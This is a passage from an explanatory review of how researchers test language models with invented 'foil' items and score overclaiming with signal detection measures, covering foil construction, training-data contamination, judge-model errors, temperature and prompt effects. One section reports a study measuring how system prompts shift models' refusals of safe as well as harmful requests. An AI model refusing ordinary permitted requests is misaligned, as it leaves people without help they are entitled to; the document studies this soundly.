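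The same team later tested GPT-5 and found that it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65 per cent of runs without a warning, more than GPT-4o (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). With a warning, GPT-5's rate dropped to under 8 per cent, lower than GPT-4o's rate with a warning. If the two warnings were comparable, adding one reversed the models' ranking. Researchers comparing models on foils therefore need to give them the same instructions.

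Like the students who were warned about foils, the warned models may also have become warier of real items. Every case contained an invented detail, so the results cannot be used to tell whether these models also doubted real tests and symptoms. A model that doubted half of a patient's real results would be of little use to a doctor, even if it accepted few foils.

The harm from a fabrication depends on what the model invents. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions in May and June 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was its developer's newest at the time. Forty-five of the questions named something invented, such as a type of brace, either as the subject or as a detail in a realistic clinical question.

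Almost 90 per cent of the 500 answers contained a hallucination by the broadest definition, but most of these hallucinations were references that the researchers could not verify. Only 13 per cent of answers contained a hallucination that might change a patient's treatment. That rate varied little between models, from 10 to 16 per cent, while the overall rate ranged from 73 to 100 per cent. A clinic that chose a model by its overall hallucination rate would therefore be selecting mostly for better references.

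Of the 225 answers to questions with an invented item, 60 (27 per cent) were serious in this sense, compared with 5 of the 275 answers to ordinary questions. The difference is partly due to the researchers' rules. An answer could count as describing a fabricated treatment only if the question had named something invented, so ordinary questions had few ways to produce a serious error. The rules also did not count any answer with a cautious phrase as serious. The 27 per cent rate is more useful than the comparison because it measures how often these models gave unqualified and potentially harmful advice about something that does not exist.

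*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a test of 17 models on requests for code that uses an invented method. Even the largest models sometimes fabricated with confidence. In 18 per cent of the hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things, the model wrote ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. Such code could pass all of a programmer's tests, and only the claim that it implements the requested method would be false.

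The two oldest models expressed some doubt in only 4 per cent of their fabrications. Models that fabricated less often tended to express doubt in a larger share of their fabrications, although with 17 models this relationship could be due to chance. Fabrications that express doubt are hard to classify because the programmer receives both a warning that something is wrong and the code.

### When the model can search the web

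Many of these tests measure how a model answers from memory. Allaf and Ozcan, for example, gave their models no web access, but the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps these systems abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because it returns no matches. They report this informally and give no rates, so their work doesn't show how much search reduces the problem.

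Web search ought to help most with foils like these, which include only names that did not appear in a huge collection of text. A model that searches for "pericline circuit" and finds nothing has good reason to doubt that the term exists. A real but very rare term is harder. The search may return a page or two, enough to suggest that the term exists but not enough to explain it, and the model may invent the rest. In languages with less material online, a search may find nothing about something real, and the model may wrongly abstain.

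Some users cannot rely on search. A hospital may not want a model to send details of a patient's case to an outside service, and some organisations lack the money or equipment for it. Jung and Gonen point out that these restrictions are common in health care and national security, where a fabrication could do particular harm. Tests without search give the relevant rates for these users, provided that the researchers tested the same model.

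Search also changes what a researcher can conclude from an abstention. A model that abstains without searching has in some way responded to the name as unfamiliar, but one that abstains after a search finds nothing may only be following the search results. That abstention may be just as useful to the person asking, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave if the search tool failed. Foils also end up on the web once researchers publish them, so a search for cholarine may now lead the model to articles about the OCQ that identify the word as a foil.

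## How should foils for a model be made and checked?

Published foils such as cholarine are of little use for testing models that can look them up, so researchers need new ones. They often need so many that they have to generate them with a program. Each foil must name something that does not exist, look as plausible as the real items on the list, and give no clue that it is invented.

Invented names of people easily fail the first condition, because a believable name probably belongs to somebody. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026), a language model invented names to replace those of real people, such as an Australian-sounding name for the cyclist Allan Peiper. When the researchers searched the training text of the models they were testing, the invented names that turned up most often came from questions about where people were born or died.

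An implausible foil is too easy to reject. PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's collection of invented concepts, includes "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" and "Hama Battle of Fort". A model may reject these only because their words are in a strange order.

A foil can also read well and still contain a clue that it is fake. Another PhantomBench item, "Polish Amarante municipal election", refers to a town that is in Portugal. Sometimes a name simply sounds invented. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) separated countries with obviously invented names, such as "Karvistan", from foils like the "Treaty of Valmora", which they thought a model could identify only from knowledge of the world. They also included real places that sound invented, such as Vanuatu. A model that rejects both Karvistan and Vanuatu is probably judging by sound.

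### How PhantomBench makes its foils

Jung and Gonen built their foils out of real names from 17 datasets, which keeps the vocabulary realistic. To make terms, their program joins the start of one word to the end of another. It cuts the words at a common prefix or suffix so that the result still looks like a word. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule".

The program then takes a real term and replaces half of its words with others from a pool of real and blended words, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". Many foils contain no blended word, such as "pericline circuit", which combines two real words that nobody seems to have put together.

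For events and other named things, the program looks for sequences of two or three words that recur within a category, such as "Methods in" among conferences and "Battle for" among historical events. It then adds a rarer word or phrase from the same category, which produces "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner". If the sequence starts or ends with a preposition or an article, the new phrase goes there. Otherwise the program adds a phrase to each side with a probability of 30 per cent, which would explain "Hama Battle of Fort".

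Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, academic papers, code and encyclopaedias. They looked for each name as generated, in capitals, in title case and in lower case, and discarded it if any version appeared.

Finally, two fluent English speakers rated a small sample of names on a five-point scale for how plausible and how specific they were, since a phrase like "purple vegetable" is too general to name anything in particular. The sample had 50 terms (ten real but rare) and 60 named things (twelve real but rare). The table's last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if invented and real names did not differ.

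| Rating | Invented | Real but rare | p |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Terms, plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | .13 |
| Terms, specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | .77 |
| Named things, plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | .08 |
| Named things, specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | .02 |

The invented events and other named things were clearly less specific than real ones. The other differences are not statistically significant, but the foils may still not match the real items, because with only ten or twelve real names in each comparison, the researchers could have missed quite large differences. The gap in plausibility for named things, for example, is more than half a point. The raters also hardly agreed about which terms were plausible, with agreement of .06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor might have judged the medical terms differently.

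A foil's meaning is easier to guess when its name is less specific. A model that calls the "London Runway International Auto Fashion Show" a fashion show in London has done little more than repeat the name. "Delta Air train crash" could describe any accident involving the airline and a train.

"Levamisole dermatitis" is even harder to defend as a foil. Doctors have reported skin damage in people exposed to levamisole, so the condition may well exist even if the phrase is new. A dermatologist who explained it would not necessarily be overclaiming.

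Researchers can avoid this by choosing names whose parts do not suggest a meaning, or by asking for something that cannot be inferred from the name, such as who first described the condition. But the question they choose will affect the result, since several models fabricated definitions far more often than dates.

### Evidence that a foil does not exist

Finding no match in 2.3 trillion tokens is good evidence that an item does not exist, but no search can prove it. The version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen used ends in 2023, so searching it cannot rule out a festival founded in 2024 or a drug named in 2025. It is also mainly in English, and a local election in Poland may have been recorded only in Polish.

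An exact search also misses variants of a name, such as one with a hyphen, an accent, a plural or a different word order. "Battle for Wagner" is very close to the name of the real battles for Fort Wagner in the American Civil War. A model that describes those battles has probably matched a slightly wrong name to a real event.

Searching a single database is weaker evidence that an item doesn't exist. Bang and colleagues made species names by mixing words from a database of about 145,000 taxonomic records, then checked the names only against that same database. Biologists have named well over a million species, so some of the invented names could be real. They checked their invented businesses, events and products with a web search.

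*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more thorough check. A program builds names letter by letter, choosing each letter according to how often it follows the ones before it in real names. The researchers then compare invented places with the GeoNames database and invented drugs and diseases with biomedical databases, and check all of them with web searches. Names made this way have no parts that hint at a meaning, though some may sound as invented as Karvistan. Even after these checks, the paper describes the names only as intentionally unfamiliar and does not treat the checks as proof that a model never saw the names in training.

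An invented name can still appear in a model's training data. Srinivas and colleagues could check for this because they tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on a single public collection of text. For each of eight types of question, they searched that collection for a sample of 1,000 names, half of them invented. Across the question types, the median number of appearances ranged from 112 to 1,989 for the real names and from 0 to 2 for the invented ones. Where the median was 2, at least half of the invented names appeared at least twice. Researchers can't repeat this check on most commercial models, because the developers don't publish the training data.

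Names from novels and games are also unsuitable as foils, because there is something to know about them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) therefore puts fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes in a separate class from made-up names such as "Rhaela Durcett". The researchers also discarded the five of 156 candidates that Llama 3.3 70B, the model they were studying, misclassified. Four of the five were made-up names.

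That is reasonable for their purpose of measuring how further training changes a model's beliefs. But it would spoil a test of overclaiming, because it removes the foils that the model wrongly accepts. If the model accepts four of about 50 foils, its false-alarm rate is about 8 per cent, and removing those four lowers the rate to zero. A researcher should discard a foil only on evidence about the foil itself, such as a match in a database.

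### When foils enter the training data

A foil may also stop working after it is published, because developers train models on web text, which includes many published questionnaires and their scoring instructions. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs that 21 models had learned four such questionnaires, on personality, values, morality and the dark triad, from their training data.

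When the most important word in each item was hidden, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models could also match items to the traits they measure. When asked for an answer that would produce a particular score on a five-point scale, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by about 1.7.

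Some of this may be understanding rather than memory. A model can work out that an item about being talkative measures extraversion without having seen the questionnaire. When models tried to reproduce an item from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, their attempts were on average no closer to the original than a general description of the trait. GPT-5's attempts were noticeably closer, so it is more likely to have memorised items.

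Han and colleagues did not test the OCQ, but a model that has learned how the OCQ works can identify cholarine as a foil and rate it 0, which would make its false-alarm rate too low. This might partly explain GPT-3.5's perfect score in 2023.

Publication can have the opposite effect if people write about an invented item as though it were real. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review). The preprints contained obvious jokes, including thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up.

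By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease bixonimania a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains these answers mainly by how developers collect training data. But the answers came only a few months after the posts about the disease, so some of the chatbots probably found the posts through web search.

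The invented disease then reached a medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light. The journal's editor withdrew the article in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), says the reason was three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and that the authors disagree.

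Bixonimania no longer works as a foil because a model that describes it as a disease may be repeating a journal article, and one that calls it a hoax may be repeating news coverage. Neither answer shows how the model responds to a name that was not in its training data. Osmanovic Thunström planted the disease deliberately, so the case does not show how often foils become documented by accident.

One precaution is to make new foils for every test. Bang and colleagues do this with a program, and their results varied little over three runs. Jung and Gonen intend their pipeline to serve the same purpose.

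If a language model generates the fake names, it may later identify them as fake. Bang and colleagues noticed this risk and used three models from different developers, two to propose names and one to combine them. The effect was not consistent across models. Mistral Nemo accepted 75 per cent of its own names, a lower rate than for other models' names, while Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own names than on others'.

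### Matching the real items

A list without real items can be misleading. Google's Gemma 2 9B accepted 70 per cent of the animals, 77 per cent of the plants and 88 per cent of the bacteria that Bang and colleagues invented, but none of the medicines. This was because it refused to give information about any medicine, not because it was better informed about them. Including a few real medicines would have revealed this.

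The real items also have to include rare ones. If all of them are famous, a model can get an excellent score by rejecting anything that rarely appeared in its training data, even though it would also wrongly reject a real but obscure species.

Jung and Gonen classed a concept as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma. None of the legal terms in their dataset was rare enough, so they left law out of that comparison. Galeone and colleagues used Nauru as an obscure item, but it is an independent country with an entry in any encyclopaedia, so it is obscure only relative to a country like France.

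A concept that appears only once or twice may be as unfamiliar to a model as any foil, so a model that says it does not know the concept may be right. Including items at several levels of rarity lets a researcher see how often something has to appear before the model claims to know it.

Rare real items should resemble the foils in other respects, including subject, length, word order and specificity. Otherwise a model could separate them by form alone. One way to check is to train a simple program to tell foils from real items using only spelling and word order. If it does much better than chance, the list contains clues to which items are foils.

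An item's setting can also affect whether a model accepts it. Bang and colleagues found that models most often accepted invented businesses and events set in moderately well-known cities and countries, and less often accepted those set in very famous or very obscure ones. If the foils are all in Paris and the real items all in small towns, the comparison will be misleading.

### Scoring free-text answers

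When a model answers in sentences, someone has to decide what counts as a claim. Researchers generally leave this to another language model when there are thousands of answers. The judge that Bang and colleagues used for their invented items agreed with human readers on 94.8 per cent of 440 answers.

That sounds good enough, but it leaves 23 disagreements, and their direction matters. Let t be the true share of answers that claim an item, m the share of claims that the judge misses, and f the share of abstentions that it mistakes for claims. The judge will then report:

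reported rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose m and f are both 5 per cent. If a model really claims half of the foils, the reported rate is 50 per cent, because the errors cancel. If it claims only 4 per cent, the reported rate is 8.6 per cent, more than twice the true figure. Errors by the judge therefore distort the results most for the most careful models. A researcher who has measured both error rates can correct for them:

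t = (reported rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

In the second example, this gives (.086 − .05)/.90, or 4 per cent. The researcher must measure the judge's errors separately for each model, since a judge may misread one model's style more often than another's. Bang and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 405B accepted only 2.3 per cent of their invented businesses, events and products. A judge that mistook 5 per cent of that model's abstentions for claims would have produced a higher figure, so its errors cannot have been spread evenly across models.

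The judge's instructions can introduce another bias. Jung and Gonen's prompt tells the judge that the item does not exist. To compare false-alarm and hit rates, a researcher should instead use the same wording for every item and not tell the judge which ones are real.

When measuring overclaiming, an answer that a term has no particular date or place should count as a claim rather than an abstention, because it implies that the model knows what the term is. Jung and Gonen's scoring does not count such answers as claims.

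### A small item set

The following set uses scientific names of animals. The foil, *Penapis lusitanica*, comes from Bang and colleagues. The rare item, *Nesomys narindaensis*, is an extinct rodent from Madagascar that they mention as an example of a little-known topic. The common item is the brown rat. The existence question is "Is there an animal species called X?" and the presupposing question is "When did zoologists first describe X?"

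| Item | Claims on the existence question | Claims on the presupposing question |
|---|---|---|
| *Penapis lusitanica* (foil) | Yes, or a description of the animal. Any claim is false. | Any year, or an answer that treats the species as real. Any claim is false. |
| *Nesomys narindaensis* (rare) | Yes, or a description of the animal. | Any year, or an answer that treats the species as real. The correct year is 2010. |
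| *Rattus norvegicus* (common) | Yes, or a description of the animal. | Any year, or an answer that treats the species as real. The correct year is 1769. |

The same rule for what counts as a claim applies to all three. A model that dates *Nesomys narindaensis* to 1887 has claimed to know the animal, so the answer counts towards the hit rate, but the researcher should record separately that the date is wrong. Otherwise a model could get a high hit rate by inventing dates for real animals.

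If the model replies that zoologists described the species long ago but that it can't recall the year, it has claimed the item, even though it gives no date. An answer is not a claim if the model says it does not know the species, asks where the user found the name, or offers a similar one. The model can also say that "lusitanica" suggests Portugal and that the animal, if it exists, may live there, without claiming the item.

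*Penapis lusitanica* is only an illustration here, because a researcher would still have to search the zoological literature for the name. Bang and colleagues also published it in 2025, which is a good reason to replace it in a real test. That test would need many items of each kind. The researcher should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model that has just been asked whether an animal exists may be more careful when asked for a date.

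## Can signal detection scores be computed for language models?

The formulas for d′ and c need only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so a researcher can apply them to a language model as easily as to a student. For example, if two models each claim 10 per cent of the foils on a list, but one claims 90 per cent of the real items and the other only 50 per cent, they will differ on both d′ and c.

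| | Real items claimed (%) | Foils claimed (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

Model A is far better than the others at distinguishing real items from invented ones, but a researcher who looked only at the foils would call these models equally reliable. The hallucination rate that Jung and Gonen report is a false-alarm rate, so they needed a separate check on real concepts.

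The difference in c between the models comes entirely from the real items, as it did for the two students who claimed the same share of foils, so Model B's higher c doesn't show that it is more cautious.

Bang and colleagues' HalluLens results allow a rough calculation of signal detection scores for real models, if each real question that a model answered counts as a hit.

| Model | Real questions answered (%) | Invented items accepted (%) | d′ | c |
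|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 13 | 0.17 | 1.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 86 | 0.32 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 42 | 1.95 | −0.77 |

Llama accepted far fewer invented items than Mistral, but both were very poor at telling real items from invented ones. GPT-4o was much better at this, although it accepted three times as many invented items as Llama. These scores are only illustrative, because the models had to describe the invented items but answer short factual questions about the real ones. A proper test would use the same question for both.

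In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue that a model may hallucinate because it lacks knowledge or because its criterion for asserting something is too liberal. They offer no data, but the distinction affects how much a model would gain from more caution. If GPT-4o became cautious enough to accept only 13 per cent of the invented items, with the same d′, it would still answer about 80 per cent of the real questions. Under the same conditions, Mistral would answer only about 21 per cent, so more caution would help GPT-4o much more.

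### Perfect scores

GPT-3.5's perfect score on the OCQ has no finite d′ unless the researcher adjusts the rates first. The usual method is to add 0.5 to the number of claims and 1 to the number of items before dividing. For the OCQ's 120 real items and 30 foils, this gives:

H = 120.5/121 = .996

F = 0.5/31 = .016

d′ = 2.64 + 2.14 = 4.78

c = −½(2.64 − 2.14) = −0.25

The negative c comes entirely from the unequal numbers of items. It suggests that the model claims a little too readily, although the model made no mistakes. With 30 items of each kind, a perfect score would give a c of zero and a d′ of 4.28. The highest possible d′ also rises with the length of the list, so a perfect score on a long list looks better than one on a short list.

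Near the ceiling, one answer can change the scores a lot. If the model claimed one of the 30 foils, d′ would fall to 4.30 and c to −0.49. If it missed one of the 120 real items instead, d′ would fall to 4.39 and c would rise to −0.05.

When a model claims every real item, the hit rate can't vary, so d′ and c both depend only on the foils. For the OCQ, c then always equals d′/2 − 2.64. Because the two scores carry the same information, a researcher can't use them to separate knowledge from readiness to claim.

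Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six models remember who supplied a word. For each pair of words, the model had to either invent the second word or copy it. When asked immediately afterwards where the word had come from, every model recognised all the words it had invented. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that d′ in this condition reflected how conservatively the models answered, not how well they could tell the sources apart.

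Rare real items solve the problem if the model misses some of them. Researchers can also record how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. With many open models, they can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, which serve the same purpose as a person's ratings from 0 to 6.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used such probabilities when asking models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95 per cent of the texts, so its hits and false alarms were not very informative. The probabilities still varied from text to text, and Laubrock used them to calculate the area under the ROC curve and convert it to d′ (√2 × z of the area). This version also has a ceiling of 3.64 for 100 pairs of items and 4.54 for 748. Some commercial developers don't disclose the probabilities,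 so researchers have to ask their models for ratings instead.

### Knowing what is real and knowing when one is wrong

Some researchers use signal detection for a different task, in which a model must tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. A model might correctly reject cholarine but be just as confident about a wrong discovery date for chlorine as about the right one. Its d′ would be high on a foil test and near zero on this task, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

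In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small open models 8,000 trivia and search questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less probable words. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in each answer. A model did well if its right answers tended to have higher probabilities than its wrong ones.

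Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a payoff in a human experiment. If people earn more for each hit, they say yes more often, but they don't get better at hearing the tone. Raising the temperature changed both scores. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no training to follow instructions, the area under the ROC curve on the trivia questions rose from .75 to .86 as the temperature went from 0.1 to 2, and c rose from −2.51 to −1.43. The share of correct answers fell from 59 to 34 per cent, so the model had not become more knowledgeable.

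The comparison with payoffs fails partly because temperature changes the answer itself. A person hears the same tone whatever the payoff, but a model at a high temperature may write a different, less probable answer. The meaning of c is also doubtful, because Cacioli set fixed cutoffs on the probability scale and the models never decided whether to claim anything. If a higher temperature makes answers less probable, fewer will pass a fixed cutoff, and the model will look more cautious.

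*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) added a fourth model, which brought the total to 224,000 trials. It explains that open questions fit signal detection poorly because every question has an answer, so there are no trials without a signal, and because the model never has to choose between yes and no. A foil test that asks whether items exist includes both trials without a signal and a yes-or-no choice.

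The later study also found that the program that marked the answers often missed a correct one inside a longer sentence. It rejected 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's. After corrections, the models' measured accuracy rose by 2.7 to 13.3 percentage points. An earlier version had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. The corrected rank correlation was −.80 instead of −1.00 on the trivia questions and zero on the search questions, so Cacioli withdrew the claim.

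The earlier study describes a similar scoring method and assumes that missed answers affect all conditions equally. That now seems unlikely for comparisons between models. Comparisons of one model at different temperatures are safer, but the later study complicates those too. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, three of its four models became less accurate, but their confidence stayed about as informative. The two studies use different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

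The assumption of equal spread is also a problem. From the same answers by base Llama, one study estimates the ratio of the spreads at 0.78 and the other at 1.18, probably because they divide the confidence scale differently. These ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, so it is unclear even whether right or wrong answers vary more. A researcher who uses dₐ to allow for unequal spread on a foil test should therefore check that the result doesn't depend on the choice of cutoffs.

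Temperature would have a different effect on a foil test with yes-or-no answers. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 90 per cent chance of claiming each real item and a 10 per cent chance of claiming each foil. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of each answer, so the chances become 75 and 25 per cent. Accuracy falls from 2.56 to 1.35 but c stays at zero, because the higher temperature adds noise to the answers without biasing the model towards claiming items.

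### Instructions that move the threshold

Instructions are a more natural way to change a model's readiness to claim. Developers usually give a model instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how system prompts affected 13 models' refusals of harmful requests, without using foils. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, so a low c meant the model refused readily.

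They wrote eight kinds of prompt, including ones that stressed answering, refusing or asking for clarification, and varied how explicit each kind was. On average, c was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower with the latter for all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.36, roughly the average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the refusal rate from about 73 to 81 per cent for unsafe requests and from about 4 to 7 per cent for safe ones.

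The kind of prompt had a smaller effect on d′, which ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 among the prompts that differed most clearly. More explicit prompts lowered the threshold c from 0.51 to 0.36 without significantly changing d′. Both c and d′ varied much more between models than between prompts.

The results for the three strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are less certain because each answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt. Some labels may also be wrong. Llama 3.1 8B judged the answers, and a human rater who checked 105 answers from the three strongest models agreed with the final label 69 per cent of the time.

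Laubrock told models that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from an AI, which is closer to the note that warned students about foils. Raising the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent moved c by 1.19 on average, and whenever c moved, it moved towards answering "AI". Accuracy changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Even reversing the order of the two possible answers moved c by 0.78.

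A rational judge would also answer "AI" more readily after hearing that 80 per cent of the texts were written by AI. Laubrock calculated how far the log-odds should shift and compared this with the models' answers. Base models shifted by 6 to 51 per cent of the ideal amount. After further training to act as assistants, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Laubrock reworded the sentence for two of them, and they shifted less. If foil tests work the same way, a model may react far too strongly to a warning that some items are invented, and reject many real ones.

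Instructions do not always have such a clear effect. When Cacioli used prompts that encouraged bold or careful answers to factual questions, c did not shift in steps as expected, perhaps because the task had no yes-or-no decision for the prompts to influence. The careful prompt made the two models refuse 8 to 11 per cent of questions and slightly reduced their sensitivity.

A model may sometimes abstain because of the form of the prompt. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that changing the prompt raised the measured abstention effect by 34.5 percentage points. A random word such as "Cerulean" triggered the effect almost as well as "Unknown". If a foil test offers "I don't know this term" as an option, the option itself may cause some of the model's abstentions.

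Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together, so a score for "GPT-4o" or "Llama 3" is incomplete without the prompt. Two laboratories that give the same model the same items could report quite different values of c if one asks "Is X real or invented?" and the other asks "Is X invented or real?"

### What counts as a respondent?

In their first study, Paulhus and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each of 137 respondents. A researcher who tests one model once with one prompt gets only one pair of scores. The researcher could get more by repeating the test, varying the prompt or adding models, but each of these would answer a different question.

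In a second experiment, Ranjan and colleagues repeated the test in 200 simulated conversations for every combination of model and condition, and treated each conversation as a participant. They set the temperature to zero, at which a model picks its most probable word each time. The conversations must therefore have differed mainly because of the test words and their order.

Averaging 200 conversations with Llama 3.3 gives a precise estimate of how that model behaves under one set of instructions. A researcher could learn something about students in general by testing 200 of them, but these conversations don't show how much models differ because they all come from one model. A new version released the next day could also score differently.

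For a claim about models in general, the model family is a better unit of analysis, because models from one developer share much of their data and training. Laubrock tested whether training a base model to be an assistant makes it worse at recognising AI-written text. d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, which covered six base models and three collections of text. Laubrock averaged the results for each family and found a mean change of −0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to −0.11. The p-value was .012 with the six families as the unit, and .003 in an analysis that treated the comparisons as more nearly independent.

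Researchers should also vary their prompts. When Laubrock put the question before the text instead of after it, the estimated effect of training in a single comparison changed by 0.30 on average. The typical effect was only 0.43, so a researcher using only one prompt could have been badly wrong about a particular model.

The source of the noise matters for the same reason. In the human theory, familiarity varies from item to item, and a person's attention may also vary from moment to moment. A model at a temperature of zero should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from small numerical differences between computers, so the overlap between real items and foils comes from the items alone. At higher temperatures, random sampling adds to the overlap.

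Asking a model about the same foils repeatedly shows more precisely how it responds to those foils, but adds almost no evidence about how it would respond to others. Suppose a model claims three of 30 foils every time and never claims the other 27. Its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points as an estimate for foils of that kind. Asking about each foil 100 times produces 3,000 answers, and a researcher who treated them as independent would underestimate the standard error as about 0.5 points.

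### Items that share a template

Foils that a program makes from the same pattern are not fully independent either. A model that accepts "Battle for Wagner" may well accept other invented names that begin with "Battle for". Jung and Gonen's foils share such patterns, and their questions share templates too.

If each template produces m foils, and the model's answers to foils from the same template correlate at r, the variance of the false-alarm rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent foils. With 50 templates of 20 foils each and a correlation of .3, the factor is 6.7, so the 1,000 foils provide about as much information as 149 independent ones. For a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 4.8 percentage points.

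A bootstrap can allow for this without a formula. The researcher draws 50 templates at random from the 50 on the list, allowing repeats, and keeps all the foils from each template drawn. The researcher does the same with the real items, then calculates d′ and c, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results for each score gives its interval. Laubrock used this method, keeping together all texts that came from the same human original.

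The number of groups limits what any such method can do. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, so they provided less evidence than 103 independent segments would have. A test with 60,000 foils from a few dozen patterns would have the same weakness.

### Has training changed the threshold or the knowledge?

When a developer trains a model to abstain more often, neither the false-alarm rate nor a change in c is enough to show whether the model has learned to recognise foils or has merely become more cautious. The next table starts with Model B and shows three possible results of training it further.

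| | Real items claimed (%) | Foils claimed (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Lower threshold | 67 | 20 | 1.28 | 0.20 |
| More real items known | 67 | 10 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| More foils rejected | 50 | 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Lowering the threshold and learning more real items both lower c, so a developer who looked only at c might mistake learning for a lower threshold. Checking d′ as well helps distinguish them, because lowering the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and learning more real items does not.

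Comparisons of existing models offer some evidence that assistant training can move the criterion. On the trivia questions, Cacioli found that the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 differed by 0.48 in the criterion, c, but had similar sensitivities of 1.45 and 1.39. However, the areas under their ROC curves were .84 and .77, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Sensitivity was therefore similar by one measure but different by the other, so the comparison does not show that only the criterion moved.

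In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from an experiment. They asked models whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule determined the right answer and a score from −3 to 3 for how much the tool would help. They used each model's answers to estimate its sensitivity and the score at which it was equally likely to say yes or no.

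The researchers first made a model more likely to say yes by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, a technique called steering. They then trained an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered model's answers. In Qwen3.5 9B, the point at which yes and no were equally likely fell from 1.88 to 0.86, while sensitivity barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. A copy trained with a random pattern showed little change in either measure.

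None of the four models had a significant change in sensitivity. That alone is weak evidence because a small study can easily miss a real change, so Dong and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a change larger than 0.12. They could for only two of the four models. When they trained the same models on the correct answers instead, sensitivity rose and the criterion moved, so ordinary training may often change both.

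A preference for one word can look like a change in the criterion. Dong and colleagues checked for this by asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means the tool is useful. Most of the shift they had produced was a preference for "yes". But on tests without yes-or-no answers, two models also became readier to act, and more so than copies trained only to favour "yes". In a foil test, the researcher could ask both "Is cholarine real?" and "Is cholarine invented?", because a model that says yes to both probably favours the word "yes".

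To show that training moved the criterion and not knowledge, a researcher would need to test the model before and after training with identically worded prompts and new foils. The rates at which the model claims to know real items and foils should not be close to 0 or 100 per cent. The two rates should rise or fall together, as they would along a single ROC curve. The researcher should also set a margin for d′ in advance and show that any change falls within it. Repeating the training from several random starting points, with a control trained on irrelevant examples, would help to rule out chance and the effect of extra training alone.

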